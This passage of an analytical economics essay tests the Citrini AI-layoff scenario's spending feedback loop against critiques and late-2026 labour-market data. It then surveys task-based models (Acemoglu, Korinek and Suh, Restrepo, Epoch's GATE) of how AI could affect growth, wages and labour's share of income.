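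One way to separate these would be to compare the companies that Citrini named, such as DoorDash and American Express, with similar companies that it didn't, in the hours after publication. If the shares of the named companies fell further, the essay probably had an effect. But that would only show that investors believed the story, or expected other investors to believe it. It would not be evidence that office layoffs lead to mortgage defaults.

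### How strong is the spending loop?

Citrini describes its central loop as having "no natural brake". AI improves, companies cut staff, the people they lay off spend less, and companies that lose sales cut more staff. Whether this becomes a collapse depends on the feedback gain, which is the size of each round of cuts relative to the one before.

Here is an example with invented numbers. AI lets firms cut their payroll by 100, in whatever unit. The workers who lose this pay spend 90 less. But the money has not vanished, because shareholders receive higher profits and customers pay lower prices, and together they spend 60 more. Total spending therefore falls by 30. Firms respond to the lost sales by cutting payroll by half that amount, 15. The feedback gain is 15 ÷ 100, or 0.15, so the next round of cuts is 2.25, and the one after that is about 0.3. Added up over all rounds,

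total cuts = first cut ÷ (1 − gain) = 100 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 118.

The spending loop increases the original loss by about 18 percent but does not cause a spiral. The numbers in this table are also only illustrations, and other assumptions would give different totals.

| Spending lost per 100 of payroll cut | Payroll cut per 100 of lost sales | Feedback gain | Total cuts after a first cut of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
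| 30 | 50 | 0.15 | 118 |
| 60 | 50 | 0.30 | 143 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.64 | 278 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | No limit |

Time does not appear in the formula. With a gain of 0.15, total cuts reach 117 after two further rounds. If each round takes six months, that is one year after the first cut, and if each takes two years, it is four years after. The date moves and the total stays at 118. (This assumes that the gain itself doesn't change while everyone waits, which may be false if governments use the time to act.)

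The loop has no brake only if its gain reaches one. That would happen if each dollar of lost pay reduced total spending by a full dollar, after counting what shareholders and customers spend, and each dollar of lost sales led firms to cut a full dollar of payroll. If one of these amounts is smaller, the other must be larger to compensate.

In Citrini's scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But by its own figures, white-collar workers account for 75 percent of that spending, so if 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. For it to fall by 3 or 4 percent, the people who lose their jobs must spend far more than the average white-collar worker, or people who still have jobs must cut back as well. Citrini claims both. Both claims are plausible, since high earners account for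 a lot of spending and frightened people save more. But the two effects would have to be quite large to produce the estimate, which also leaves out what shareholders do with the higher profits.

Firms might also cut more than a dollar of payroll for each dollar of lost sales. A company that had put off using AI might respond to losing a big customer by automating a whole department. But it can automate each department only once, so a gain above one would not last. The loop would stop once firms had cut all the workers they could do without.

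Credit trouble would raise the gain further. If tighter lending removed another 40 of spending for every 100 of payroll cut, the gain in the first row of the table would rise from 0.15 to 0.35 and the total from 118 to 154. The real number is hard to guess because financial crises tend to arrive suddenly, when lenders run short of capital and have to sell. Citrini has the big fund managers reporting that 7 to 13 percent of their assets are exposed to software. If all those loans fell to 58 cents on the dollar, as Zendesk's does, the loss would be about 3 to 5.5 percent of assets. An insurer with the same exposure and capital worth 10 percent of its assets could absorb that loss, but one with 4 percent might not. An economist could therefore test this link today by looking at what insurers own, without predicting when AI will ruin software companies.

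### Better AI as a series of new shocks

Citrini also claims that AI "got better every quarter" and so kept causing new layoffs. Suppose that better AI leads firms to cut another 100 of payroll every year for five years, with the gain still at 0.15. Total cuts come to about 588, of which AI causes 500 directly and the spending loop adds 88. The result is terrible for workers, but the spending loop causes only a small part of it. Total cuts keep growing only while AI keeps getting better at jobs that people still hold, so whether the cuts stop depends on AI progress and the supply of new jobs.

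In the essay's third loop, companies use the money saved on staff to buy AI that replaces more staff. Citrini describes a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. It has saved $30 million on payroll and put $15 million of that into AI. (Elsewhere Citrini writes that every dollar saved went into AI, which doesn't match these figures.) If the company spent the remaining $15 million on AI too, and that replaced another $30 million of payroll, its total costs would fall to $75 million, $30 million less than at the start. At the same rate, $20 million of that saving would buy enough AI to replace the last $40 million of payroll. Each round of cuts would be at least as large as the one before, so the gain would be at least one until the company had no one left to replace.

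However, a company would presumably automate its easiest jobs first, so the second $15 million would replace less payroll than the first unless AI had improved by then. Companies also probably don't need last year's savings to pay for more automation. A large company that could replace $2 of payroll with $1 of AI would borrow the money rather than wait. Again, the limit is mostly what AI can do and what it costs.

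The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many people AI would have to put out of work directly. Unemployment was about 4.3 percent when the essay came out, so it would have to rise 5.9 points to reach 10.2 percent. If the spending loop has a gain of 0.15 for jobs as well as for payroll, AI itself must put about 5 percent of the labour force out of work. That is roughly a tenth of all white-collar workers, and it counts only those who stay unemployed. The product manager who now drives for Uber has a job, so she doesn't add to the unemployment rate. If half of those who lose office jobs find other work, AI would have to displace a fifth of white-collar workers in little more than two years. Citrini's scenario requires many people to take worse jobs, so that wages fall, and many others to find no job at all. Both can happen together, but only if the first shock is very large.

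Ernie Tedeschi, the chief economist at the payments company Stripe, called it useful to think through the risks, but in a post that Axios quoted, his default answer to whether AI will be radically different from earlier shocks was "No, not fundamentally." Citrini anticipates this objection. It acknowledges that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers, but it argues that every new job earlier technologies created needed a person to do it. If AI can also do the new jobs, past recoveries are a poor guide. This argument depends on AI being very general, and is weaker if AI can do most of an office worker's tasks but still needs a person for the rest.

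### Who would buy the output?

The best-known rebuttal is Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight. Citadel Securities is a market maker that earns money by buying and selling securities, so it is not a neutral observer of what investors believe. The note's small print says it is not investment research. Citrini, which sells research to investors, has its own interests too. Readers can check most of the disputed arguments without trusting either firm.

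Flight's first objection is that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses. In national accounting, someone has to buy everything an economy produces, whether households, firms, governments or foreigners, and unsold goods count as investment by the firm left holding them. He is objecting to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the ordinary economy.

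Flight's objection is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. The accounts also balance in a depression, because output falls until it matches what people buy. In Citrini's story, output rises in 2026 while companies invest heavily in AI, and by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. Neither the rise nor the fall breaks an accounting rule. The objection does count against a later passage, set in 2028, where Citrini writes that the output is "still there" but no longer passes through households, because somebody else would then have to be buying it.

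That somebody would probably have to be the AI industry. In Citrini's scenario, the largest data centre companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Flight puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. AI investment in the scenario therefore stays high but hardly grows, and only growth could make up for falling consumption. If household spending is 70 percent of GDP and falls by 3 percent, the gap is 2.1 percent of GDP, and AI investment would have to double to fill it. Citrini's numbers therefore fit an ordinary recession better than Ghost GDP.

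*Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, from the wealth manager Carson Group, raises the related question of where profit growth would come from if many people are out of work, since companies buying AI agents need customers too. AI suppliers could thrive for a year or two while their customers' sales fall, because each customer is moving money from wages to AI, but they could not do so indefinitely. The company in Citrini's example cuts its total costs from $105 million to $90 million, and if all its customers do the same, its sales will eventually fall as well.

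Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, denies that there would be any shortage of demand. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), he supposes that AI improves faster than he finds plausible, and argues that people would suddenly have incredible things to buy. Falling prices might tempt them to wait, but the new goods would be good enough to make them spend now. Barro quotes another economist, Brad DeLong, as calling the step from good news about productivity to bad news about the economy "a conjuring trick, not an argument".

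Cowen has a good answer to the worry that people with money won't want to spend it, but not to the worry that people who want things won't have money. Someone whose income has fallen from $180,000 to $45,000 will not buy much, however incredible the products are. People whose incomes have risen have to fill the gap, and Flight accepts that owners of capital spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. He adds that they still spend some of it, and that profits can also be invested or taxed. In the example above, workers spend 90 less and other people spend only 60 more. Cowen in effect puts that increase at 90 or more, while Citrini puts it close to zero, at least outside the AI industry.

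*Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies the same assumption, that AI destroys jobs and profit margins without "buying anything outside the sector". Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* starts from Citrini's premise but ends with prosperity, which suggests that the premise, very capable and cheap AI, doesn't determine the outcome. Estimating how much those who gain from AI will spend, and on what, requires evidence about households and firms.

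### Three possible brakes

Flight's second objection is that computing power would become expensive. Replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more of it than companies use now, and the added demand would raise its price. Firms would stop replacing people with AI on tasks where it cost more than a person.

How soon this brake would work depends on how much cheaper AI is than workers at the start, and Citrini gives two very different answers. In one example, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, so its price could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. In another, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million by spending another $15 million a year on AI. If the price of AI doubled, that extra AI would cost $30 million and the saving would disappear. If AI keeps getting cheaper, which is likely, the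 outcome depends on whether supply grows faster than demand. The company's case still shows that the loop can have a brake without government help.

Flight also argues that people confuse how fast AI can improve with how fast companies can adopt it. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. In early 2026, he found daily use of AI at work surprisingly stable and job advertisements for software engineers up 11 percent over the year. This is a strong argument against a crisis in 2028 but a weaker one against a later crisis, because an S-curve has a steep middle and could level off after AI has taken over a fifth of office work or nearly all of it. A delay would matter more if workers used it to retrain or retire, which depends on how fast adoption happens.

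The third brake is government. Axios questions the assumption that Washington would not act aggressively as unemployment rose. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks AI probably won't crash the economy and that policymakers know how to deal with it if it does. Citrini answers that cutting interest rates can't make human intelligence scarce again. That is true, but it concerns jobs, and the loop depends on spending falling. If the government replaces half of each lost wage, people who lose their jobs will spend a good deal more than they otherwise would, even if none of them returns to office work.

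Citrini seems to agree, because its fictional politicians debate such payments, funded partly by a tax on AI computing. In the story the money is late because the parties can't agree, while tax receipts run 12 percent below the official forecast. Citrini also grants that the US won't default, because it prints its own currency. So the claim is that Congress would fail to act for a year or more with unemployment near 10 percent. Citrini recalls that the government accepted deficits of 15 percent during the pandemic, although everyone then expected the emergency to end.

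Flight overreaches when he lists what a lasting fall in demand would require. His list includes near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, almost no new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. The scenario's 10.2 percent unemployment would still leave nearly nine in ten workers employed. A permanent collapse might require most of his conditions, but a severe recession requires much less.

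### The defence from stagnant wages

Some of Citrini's defenders point to wages. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* calls the argument about distribution the strongest part of the essay. According to that argument, household demand weakens if the gains go mainly to the owners of computing power and capital while labour income stagnates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports similar points from others. The Bank of America Institute found that profits were rising relative to wages and that recent productivity gains were going to corporate profits. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, pointed to Engels' pause, a period in early industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages did not.

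This evidence makes one part of the chain more believable by showing that workers can go a long time without sharing in growth, which is a problem for anyone who expects higher productivity to raise pay automatically. But everything the defenders report is also compatible with no crash, and it supports a slower, less dramatic future than Citrini's. Robert Allen, the economist who named the Engels' pause, thinks the US and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. If so, wages have stagnated for half a century without unemployment spiralling upwards, so stagnant wages alone are not enough to start Citrini's loop.

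### Checking the claims for late 2026

Several of Citrini's invented headlines are dated to the last months of 2026, so it is already possible to compare them with what happened.

| Scenario | Outcome | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Job openings below 5.5 million in October, down 15% in a year | 7.7 million, up about 8% | AI leads firms to want fewer workers |
| About 1.7 unemployed people per opening | About 0.9 | The same link |
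| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, it cuts 15% of its staff, and its shares fall 18% | Subscription revenue up 21%, shares down 27% | Customers spend less on software |
| Yield on 10-year US government debt starts falling from 4.3% to 3.2% | 5.04% in early December | Investors expect weaker spending |
| S&P 500 near 8,000 in October | About 7,730 | Investors expect AI to raise profits |
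| No sharp rise in unemployment yet | 4.0% in November | Very little so far |
| Wages fall after inflation | Pay up 3%, prices up 3.7% | AI pushes down pay, among other causes |

The scenario was most clearly wrong about job openings. According to Reuters' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026), employers had 7.739 million openings in October, or 1.09 for every unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years. Openings rose by 569,000 over the year and layoffs fell by 324,000, according to the official figures in EdexLive's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). If AI had only displaced people more slowly than Citrini imagined, one might expect a small fall in openings, so the rise means that something else had a stronger effect on openings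 than displacement did.

The figures by industry don't fit the scenario well either. In the scenario, openings collapse in software, finance and consulting. But financial firms accounted for 75 percent of October's rise in openings, and professional and business services had the largest drop in layoffs, according to NDTV Profit's *US Job Openings Rise To Highest Since 2024, Layoffs Drop* (2026). The exception is the information industry, which includes software publishers as well as film and telecoms. Its layoff rate rose to 2.7 percent, the highest on record apart from the start of the pandemic. That is consistent with Citrini being right about software and wrong, at least so far, about other office work, but it is weak evidence because it is one month's figure for a mixed group of companies.

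ServiceNow's shares fell as Citrini predicted, but the company's results don't support Citrini's explanation. After ServiceNow reported on 28 October, its shares fell 18 percent in after-hours trading, exactly the drop in Citrini's scenario. They closed the next day down 26.95 percent (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026, *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet*). Citrini attributed the fall to customers laying off staff and cancelling licences, but ServiceNow (2026) reported that subscription revenue was up 21 percent and revenue contracted for the next 12 months was up 20.5 percent.

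Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) attributes the earnings miss largely to ServiceNow's purchase of Armis, a cybersecurity company. ServiceNow also expected contracted revenue to grow by only 18.5 percent in the next quarter, partly because some customers had renewed early. Citrini's explanation is still possible. *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (finanzen.at, 2026) notes that the company didn't separate its own growth from growth it had bought, and that severance costs rose. Perhaps customers were starting to bargain harder. But 21 percent growth is hard to reconcile with customers leaving, and ServiceNow raised its sales target for AI products from $1 billion to $1.7 billion over the year, so at least for now it seems to be selling the technology that Citrini expected to ruin it.

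24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) reports an S&P 500 close of about 7,728, which is within 4 percent of Citrini's figure. That deserves some credit as a market forecast but does little to support the mechanism, because someone who expected AI to make everyone richer would also have predicted a rising market. Bond yields distinguish the two views better, and they moved opposite to what Citrini's scenario implied. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) gives a 10-year yield of 5.04 percent, with investors expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates because of inflation. Flight had predicted that AI investment would push prices up in the short run.

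Real wages fell, as in Citrini's scenario, but AI may not be the cause. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. The conflict with Iran had raised energy prices, which would reduce real wages even without AI. Pay growth was also the slowest in almost six years, so weaker demand for workers may have played a part. Before blaming AI, one would want to see pay growth slow most in the jobs that AI can do.

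The unemployment rate deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. Citrini didn't expect a sharp rise by the end of 2026, so a rate of 4 percent doesn't contradict the scenario. The rate also fell because the labour force shrank, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs in November. Retirements and the immigration crackdown helped shrink the labour force by about 178,000 that month and a million over the year. To reach 10.2 percent by June 2028, unemployment would now have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month.

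Hiring is weaker than the other figures suggest. Employers hired 5.37 million people in October, fewer than in September, although openings rose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More jobs are open, but hiring remains sluggish* (2026). If AI reduces employment mainly by making companies slower to fill vacancies, it would hurt people looking for their first job and hardly show up in layoffs. Citrini described a weak hiring rate in 2026, but its loop depends on well-paid people losing their jobs and no longer spending. Graduates who never get hired have no salary to lose, so spending would grow more slowly rather than suddenly fall.

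Citrini's starting point, the jump in coding agents, had already happened when it wrote, and ServiceNow reported that its customers' use of AI agents in live operations had grown more than 13-fold in a year. Part of the cause was therefore present, but outside the information industry the predicted effect on job openings and layoffs did not follow within the year. This is evidence against how quickly Citrini assumed better agents would lead to office layoffs, and slight evidence against the causal link itself. AI investment also boosted employment in factories and on building sites, where employers added 21,000 jobs in November. The wages from those jobs put money into the economy outside the AI industry, an effect that Citrini's loop largely leaves out.

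The later links remain untested because mass office layoffs haven't happened. Nobody has seen how much spending would fall after them, or whether insurers and homeowners could take the losses. If AI leads to heavy layoffs in one city, such as Seattle, economists could measure how much business local shops and restaurants lose and how many workers they then lay off, without waiting for a national crisis. That would give an evidence-based estimate of the feedback gain, though it would miss some things, including profits spent elsewhere and any federal response.

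## Which economic mechanisms would bring faster growth or falling wages?

Citrini's spending loop can only add to job losses that AI has already caused. To estimate how large those first losses could be, economists mostly use a task model, which treats a country's output as the result of many separate tasks, such as checking an invoice or laying a brick. In this model, AI takes over some tasks and people do the rest. A job consists of many tasks, so AI could do a third of an accountant's tasks without replacing any accountants.

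Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. People who lose tasks to machines compete for the tasks that remain, which lowers pay. But cheaper production raises total output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Economists who use task models mostly disagree about how well the economy can grow despite the tasks that AI can't do, and whether AI will leave people any tasks at all, rather than about when these changes will happen.

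### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a task model in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect, weighted by their economic value, by the average cost saving on those tasks:

productivity gain ≈ 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

That is the total gain over the decade. GDP would rise by more because firms would also invest more, but in *AI and explosive growth redux*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) still put his forecast for GDP growth at less than 2 percent over ten years.

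The result depends most on the share of tasks automated, 4.6 percent. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of those within ten years. If firms automated the full 20 percent with the same cost saving, the productivity gain would be 2.9 percent. If AI could do 60 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 40 percent, the gain would be about 24 percent, although the formula is less accurate for changes that large.

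The estimate therefore describes the AI of about 2023. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, criticise low growth forecasts in general for considering only models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. METR now tests models on software tasks that take people many hours, so the 20 percent is probably out of date, but the 23 percent may still be current because it depends on costs and on how quickly firms change.

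Evidence from the years since is compatible with a small effect. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard which found that chatbots spread rapidly but had little effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first years. In September 2026, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, still called AI's economic impact disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding, and attributed this to slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise. But if they are right about the cause, the evidence also fits a scenario in which AI can automate a much larger share of tasks but firms haven't done so yet.

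Acemoglu's 23 percent figure assumes a ten-year limit, so changing the dates would change his estimate but not his formula. There would be reason to doubt the formula if firms had clearly cut costs across a large share of tasks and national productivity still hadn't risen. The formula could also produce too low an estimate, because it counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It would miss most of the benefit if AI's main contribution turned out to be new medicines or materials.

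### Why unlimited AI might only double output

When AI becomes extremely good at some tasks but can't do others, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between tasks when their relative costs change. Multiplying two shares is therefore a poor way to predict the effect. When the elasticity is below one, tasks are complements, and having far more of one helps little without the others. For example, a building firm with unlimited free architects still needs bricklayers.

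Suppose AI automates half of all tasks, and the human labour on each remaining task stays fixed at 1. Let A be the amount of AI work on each automated task, with 1 equal to what people used to do. If the elasticity is 0.5, then

output = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5).

When A is 1, output is 1. When A is 10, output is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. As A grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 2. So once AI has grown tenfold, further progress on the automated tasks can raise output by only about another 10 percent.

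The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Case | Output with tenfold AI | Output with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks automated, elasticity 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| The same, but displaced workers move to the other half | 3.3 | 4 |
| Half of tasks automated, elasticity 2 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 90% of tasks automated, elasticity 0.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| All tasks automated | 10 | No limit |

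Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold output back weak links. According to Ruan, Jones's 2026 paper contrasts explosive growth with growth limited by bottlenecks. The table shows how the two differ. Bottlenecks no longer limit growth if tasks substitute easily for one another, or if AI automates the bottlenecks too. Otherwise, even extremely capable AI has modest effects. Under the first case's formula, making 2 percent of tasks completely free would raise output by only about 2 percent.

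People who work on weak links earn more when AI automates other tasks. In the first case, tenfold AI makes an hour of the remaining human work worth about 3.3 times as much as before, while an hour of human work on an automated task is worth about 3 percent of what it was. If the displaced workers can move to the remaining human work, everyone earns about 2.8 times their old pay. A forecaster who expects bottlenecks to keep growth low should therefore expect wages to hold up, unless many workers are stuck doing automated tasks.

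The growth rate depends on how fast AI improves, but the ceiling of 2 does not. If AI takes four years to grow tenfold, output grows by about 16 percent a year, and then growth almost stops. If it takes 40 years, output grows by 1.5 percent a year. An economist who expects a burst of very fast growth and one who expects bottlenecks to eventually limit growth may be using the same model.

One could test for weak links by tracking spending. When tasks are complements, the share of spending that goes to automated tasks should shrink as AI gets cheaper. In the example, it falls from half to 9 percent. If that share grew while the cost of those tasks collapsed, buyers would be finding ways around the human tasks, and the ceiling would be much higher or absent. The test would have to follow a fixed set of tasks, since AI's share could also grow because AI had taken over new ones.

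### Will there always be tasks left for people?

The fourth case still has a ceiling of only 10, but the fifth has none, so the last few tasks matter more than all the others. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model around these last tasks. They break work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, which stay the same even when new jobs combine them in new ways. They then rank the tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises exponentially.

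What happens next depends on how human tasks are distributed by complexity. The distribution might have an infinite tail, so that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. Or there might be a most complex task that people can do, since the brain's computing power is finite. Machines would eventually reach it and be able to do every human task. Korinek and Suh also allow for tasks that machines could do but society reserves for people, such as some of the work of judges and priests.

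Wages can collapse before machines reach the last task. As automation spreads, the available machines have more tasks to cover, while people crowd into fewer. At some point there is as much human labour on each human task as there is machinery on each automated one. People are then no longer scarcer than machines, some of them go back to doing work that a machine could do, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. This happens when

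automated share of tasks = K / (K + L),

where K is capital (machines) and L is labour, in units that do the same amount of work. With equal amounts of each, wages reach their floor when half of tasks are automated. With ten times as much capital as labour, they reach it at about 91 percent. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples of the second kind, where tasks are also strong complements, wages climb steeply until about 80 percent of tasks are automated, then begin to fall at around 83 percent and lose about 85 percent of their value.

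Building more machines makes workers relatively scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. For the case where there are always more tasks left to automate, Korinek and Suh's formulas give the speeds of automation at which the outcome changes. The results below use the values from their simulations.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
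|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what machines earn |

These figures, including wage growth of 18 percent a year, are illustrations rather than forecasts. Faster automation helps workers by making the economy more productive, but it hurts them once it is too fast for investment to keep up.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow at roughly the pace of the past century. Two AGI scenarios reach full automation, one after 20 years and the other after five. In the 20-year scenario, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, while wages stay at their floor, about 64 percent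 below their starting level under the values used in the simulation.

In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks unautomated. Wages collapse much as they do in the five-year AGI scenario. Around year nine, once investment has caught up, labor becomes scarce again and wages start to rise. Someone who looked only at wages in year five couldn't tell whether the fall was permanent.

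The model's timelines of five and 20 years are assumptions taken from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI might be five to 20 years away. Moving AGI from year five to year 20 only delays the collapse in wages, whereas an endless tail of ever more complex tasks can prevent it. Korinek, summarizing the model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), calls both the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress critical, so the model doesn't entirely separate mechanism from speed.

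It would be very hard to tell in advance which kind of tail the economy has. Suppose people still do 40 percent of tasks. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do 31 percent of all tasks after five years. If machines instead take over two percentage points of all tasks each year until none remain, people will still do 30 percent after five years. No survey of tasks could reliably detect that difference, but after 20 years the figures would be 14 percent and zero.

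The claim that pay falls to the price of the machine's work is easier to check, because it can be tested on a single kind of work. If AI had been able to translate contracts as well as people for several years, at a tenth of the price, and employers used it widely but still hired human translators for the same work at the old rate, something would be wrong with the mechanism. Customers might be paying for a human to take responsibility as well as for the translation, in which case the machine isn't doing the same task.

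If land or minerals earn 10 percent of income and their supply is fixed, investment runs into diminishing returns, and wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But reserving enough jobs for people could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh also assume a single typical household that owns all the capital, so the collapse in wages doesn't make it poor. A person who lives on a salary and owns nothing would have no capital income to replace lost wages.

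### Labour's share of income

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines the end of this process in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that enough computing power can do any valuable work, and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, meaning work that growth can't continue without. It may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

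People's pay then settles at the value of the computing power it would take to replace them. If the chips needed to do an accountant's job could earn $20,000 a year in another use, no employer would pay the accountant much more than that. Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of total income tends towards zero.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and workers receive 80, their share drops from 60 to 8 percent, but their pay rises by a third. People who quote Restrepo's result as a prediction of poverty are adding assumptions about how high pay would be and whether people own anything besides their labour.

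Growiec and colleagues focus on ownership. In their framework, production needs both physical capital and cognitive work. If AI only complements human thinking, the share of income that goes to AI services falls towards zero as AI becomes abundant, and people receive whatever doesn't go to physical capital. If AI can do all the cognitive work, the computers and robots it needs to act become the bottleneck, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent. Manual work might take longer to automate than cognitive work, so manual workers could gain for a while.

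That matters because capital is much less evenly spread than the ability to work. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues cite US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They therefore think AI will raise inequality unless governments spread the ownership of capital or the income from it.

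Restrepo's conclusion gives no date, so it can't be wrong about timing, but it is also difficult to test. Labour's current share of income is weak evidence because, by Citrini's figures, it had been falling for 50 years before AI could have been a cause. Stronger evidence against the argument would be workers still receiving more than half of income once AI could do nearly all work and computing power had grown many times over. That could happen if people insisted on buying much of what they want from other people.

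### When research feeds on itself

In all the models so far, AI raises output by doing existing work. It could have a larger effect by speeding up research, which would raise the productivity of everything else. More output would pay for more machines, which would do more research. *AI 2027* relies on a version of this loop inside the AI industry.

Korinek and Suh add it to their model by treating research as another set of tasks. Following a result by Trammell and Korinek, they find that growth accelerates without limit once machines do enough of the work. In their set-up this requires

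automated share of research > human share of production × (1 − θ).

Here θ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. It is negative if ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Suppose θ is −1, so that 1 − θ is 2. If machines do 40 percent of research and 60 percent of production, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so growth doesn't explode. If they do 60 percent of research and 80 percent of production, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.4, so growth does explode. Output in the model then becomes infinite at a finite date, which in reality means growth would keep speeding up until something the model leaves out, such as an energy shortage, stopped it.

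The explosive result does not require full automation, despite the ceiling of 2, because Korinek and Suh change an assumption for this part of the paper. They set the elasticity of substitution at one, where enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. With an elasticity of 0.5, human researchers would become weak links too, and no amount of AI could push research past a fixed speed until AI replaced them. The explosive result is therefore credible only if an elasticity of one is realistic.

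A narrower loop, in which AI improves AI software, could run faster because it needs no new factories. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an economic model by Epoch AI, cites estimates that a doubling of research effort has produced about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. If AI did all the research, doubling software efficiency would be like doubling the number of researchers. The feedback gain would be 1.25, so each round of progress would be larger than the last.

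But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and a doubling of AI researchers is worth only 0.7 doublings of research effort, the gain is 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88, which is below 1, so the loop fades out. It explodes only if a doubling of researchers is worth more than 0.8 doublings of effort. Whether the result is an explosion or a temporary boost therefore depends on small differences in numbers that nobody has measured well. Ruan describes Davidson's 2026 paper on automated AI research as setting out the demanding conditions for explosive growth.

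None of this depends on the year when AI starts to do most AI research, but the loop can be tested once it does. *GATE* reports an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance has halved about every eight months. Suppose AI had taken over nearly all research at several companies, with plenty of chips for experiments. If the halving time were still about eight months two years later, the feedback gain would probably be below one. A shorter halving time would be weaker evidence for a gain above one, because companies might simply have spent more.

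### How dates enter a model as parameters

Epoch AI's GATE model combines many of these mechanisms and puts dates on them. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute, a measure of computation that includes software improvements. More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output funds more AI. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

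GATE calculates the date of full automation, which depends mainly on T, the effective compute needed to train an AI system that can do every task. The default value of T is 10^36.5 operations, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the default is tens of billions of times larger.

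Simple arithmetic outside the model shows how much T could move the date. If recent trends continue, with training compute doubling every six months and the eight-month halving time for software, effective compute would grow about elevenfold a year. The right-hand column assumes that growth slows to threefold a year.

| Effective compute needed | Full automation at elevenfold growth | At threefold growth |
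|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | About 2032 | About 2040 |
| 10^36.5 | About 2035 | About 2047 |
| 10^41 | About 2039 | About 2057 |

GATE itself can give much earlier dates, because its simulated investors respond to expected profits by spending far more than anyone does now. A separate parameter sets how far below the final requirement, T, AI begins to take over additional tasks. By default, it begins at about 10^30.5, a millionth of T. A smaller gap makes automation start later and then go faster.

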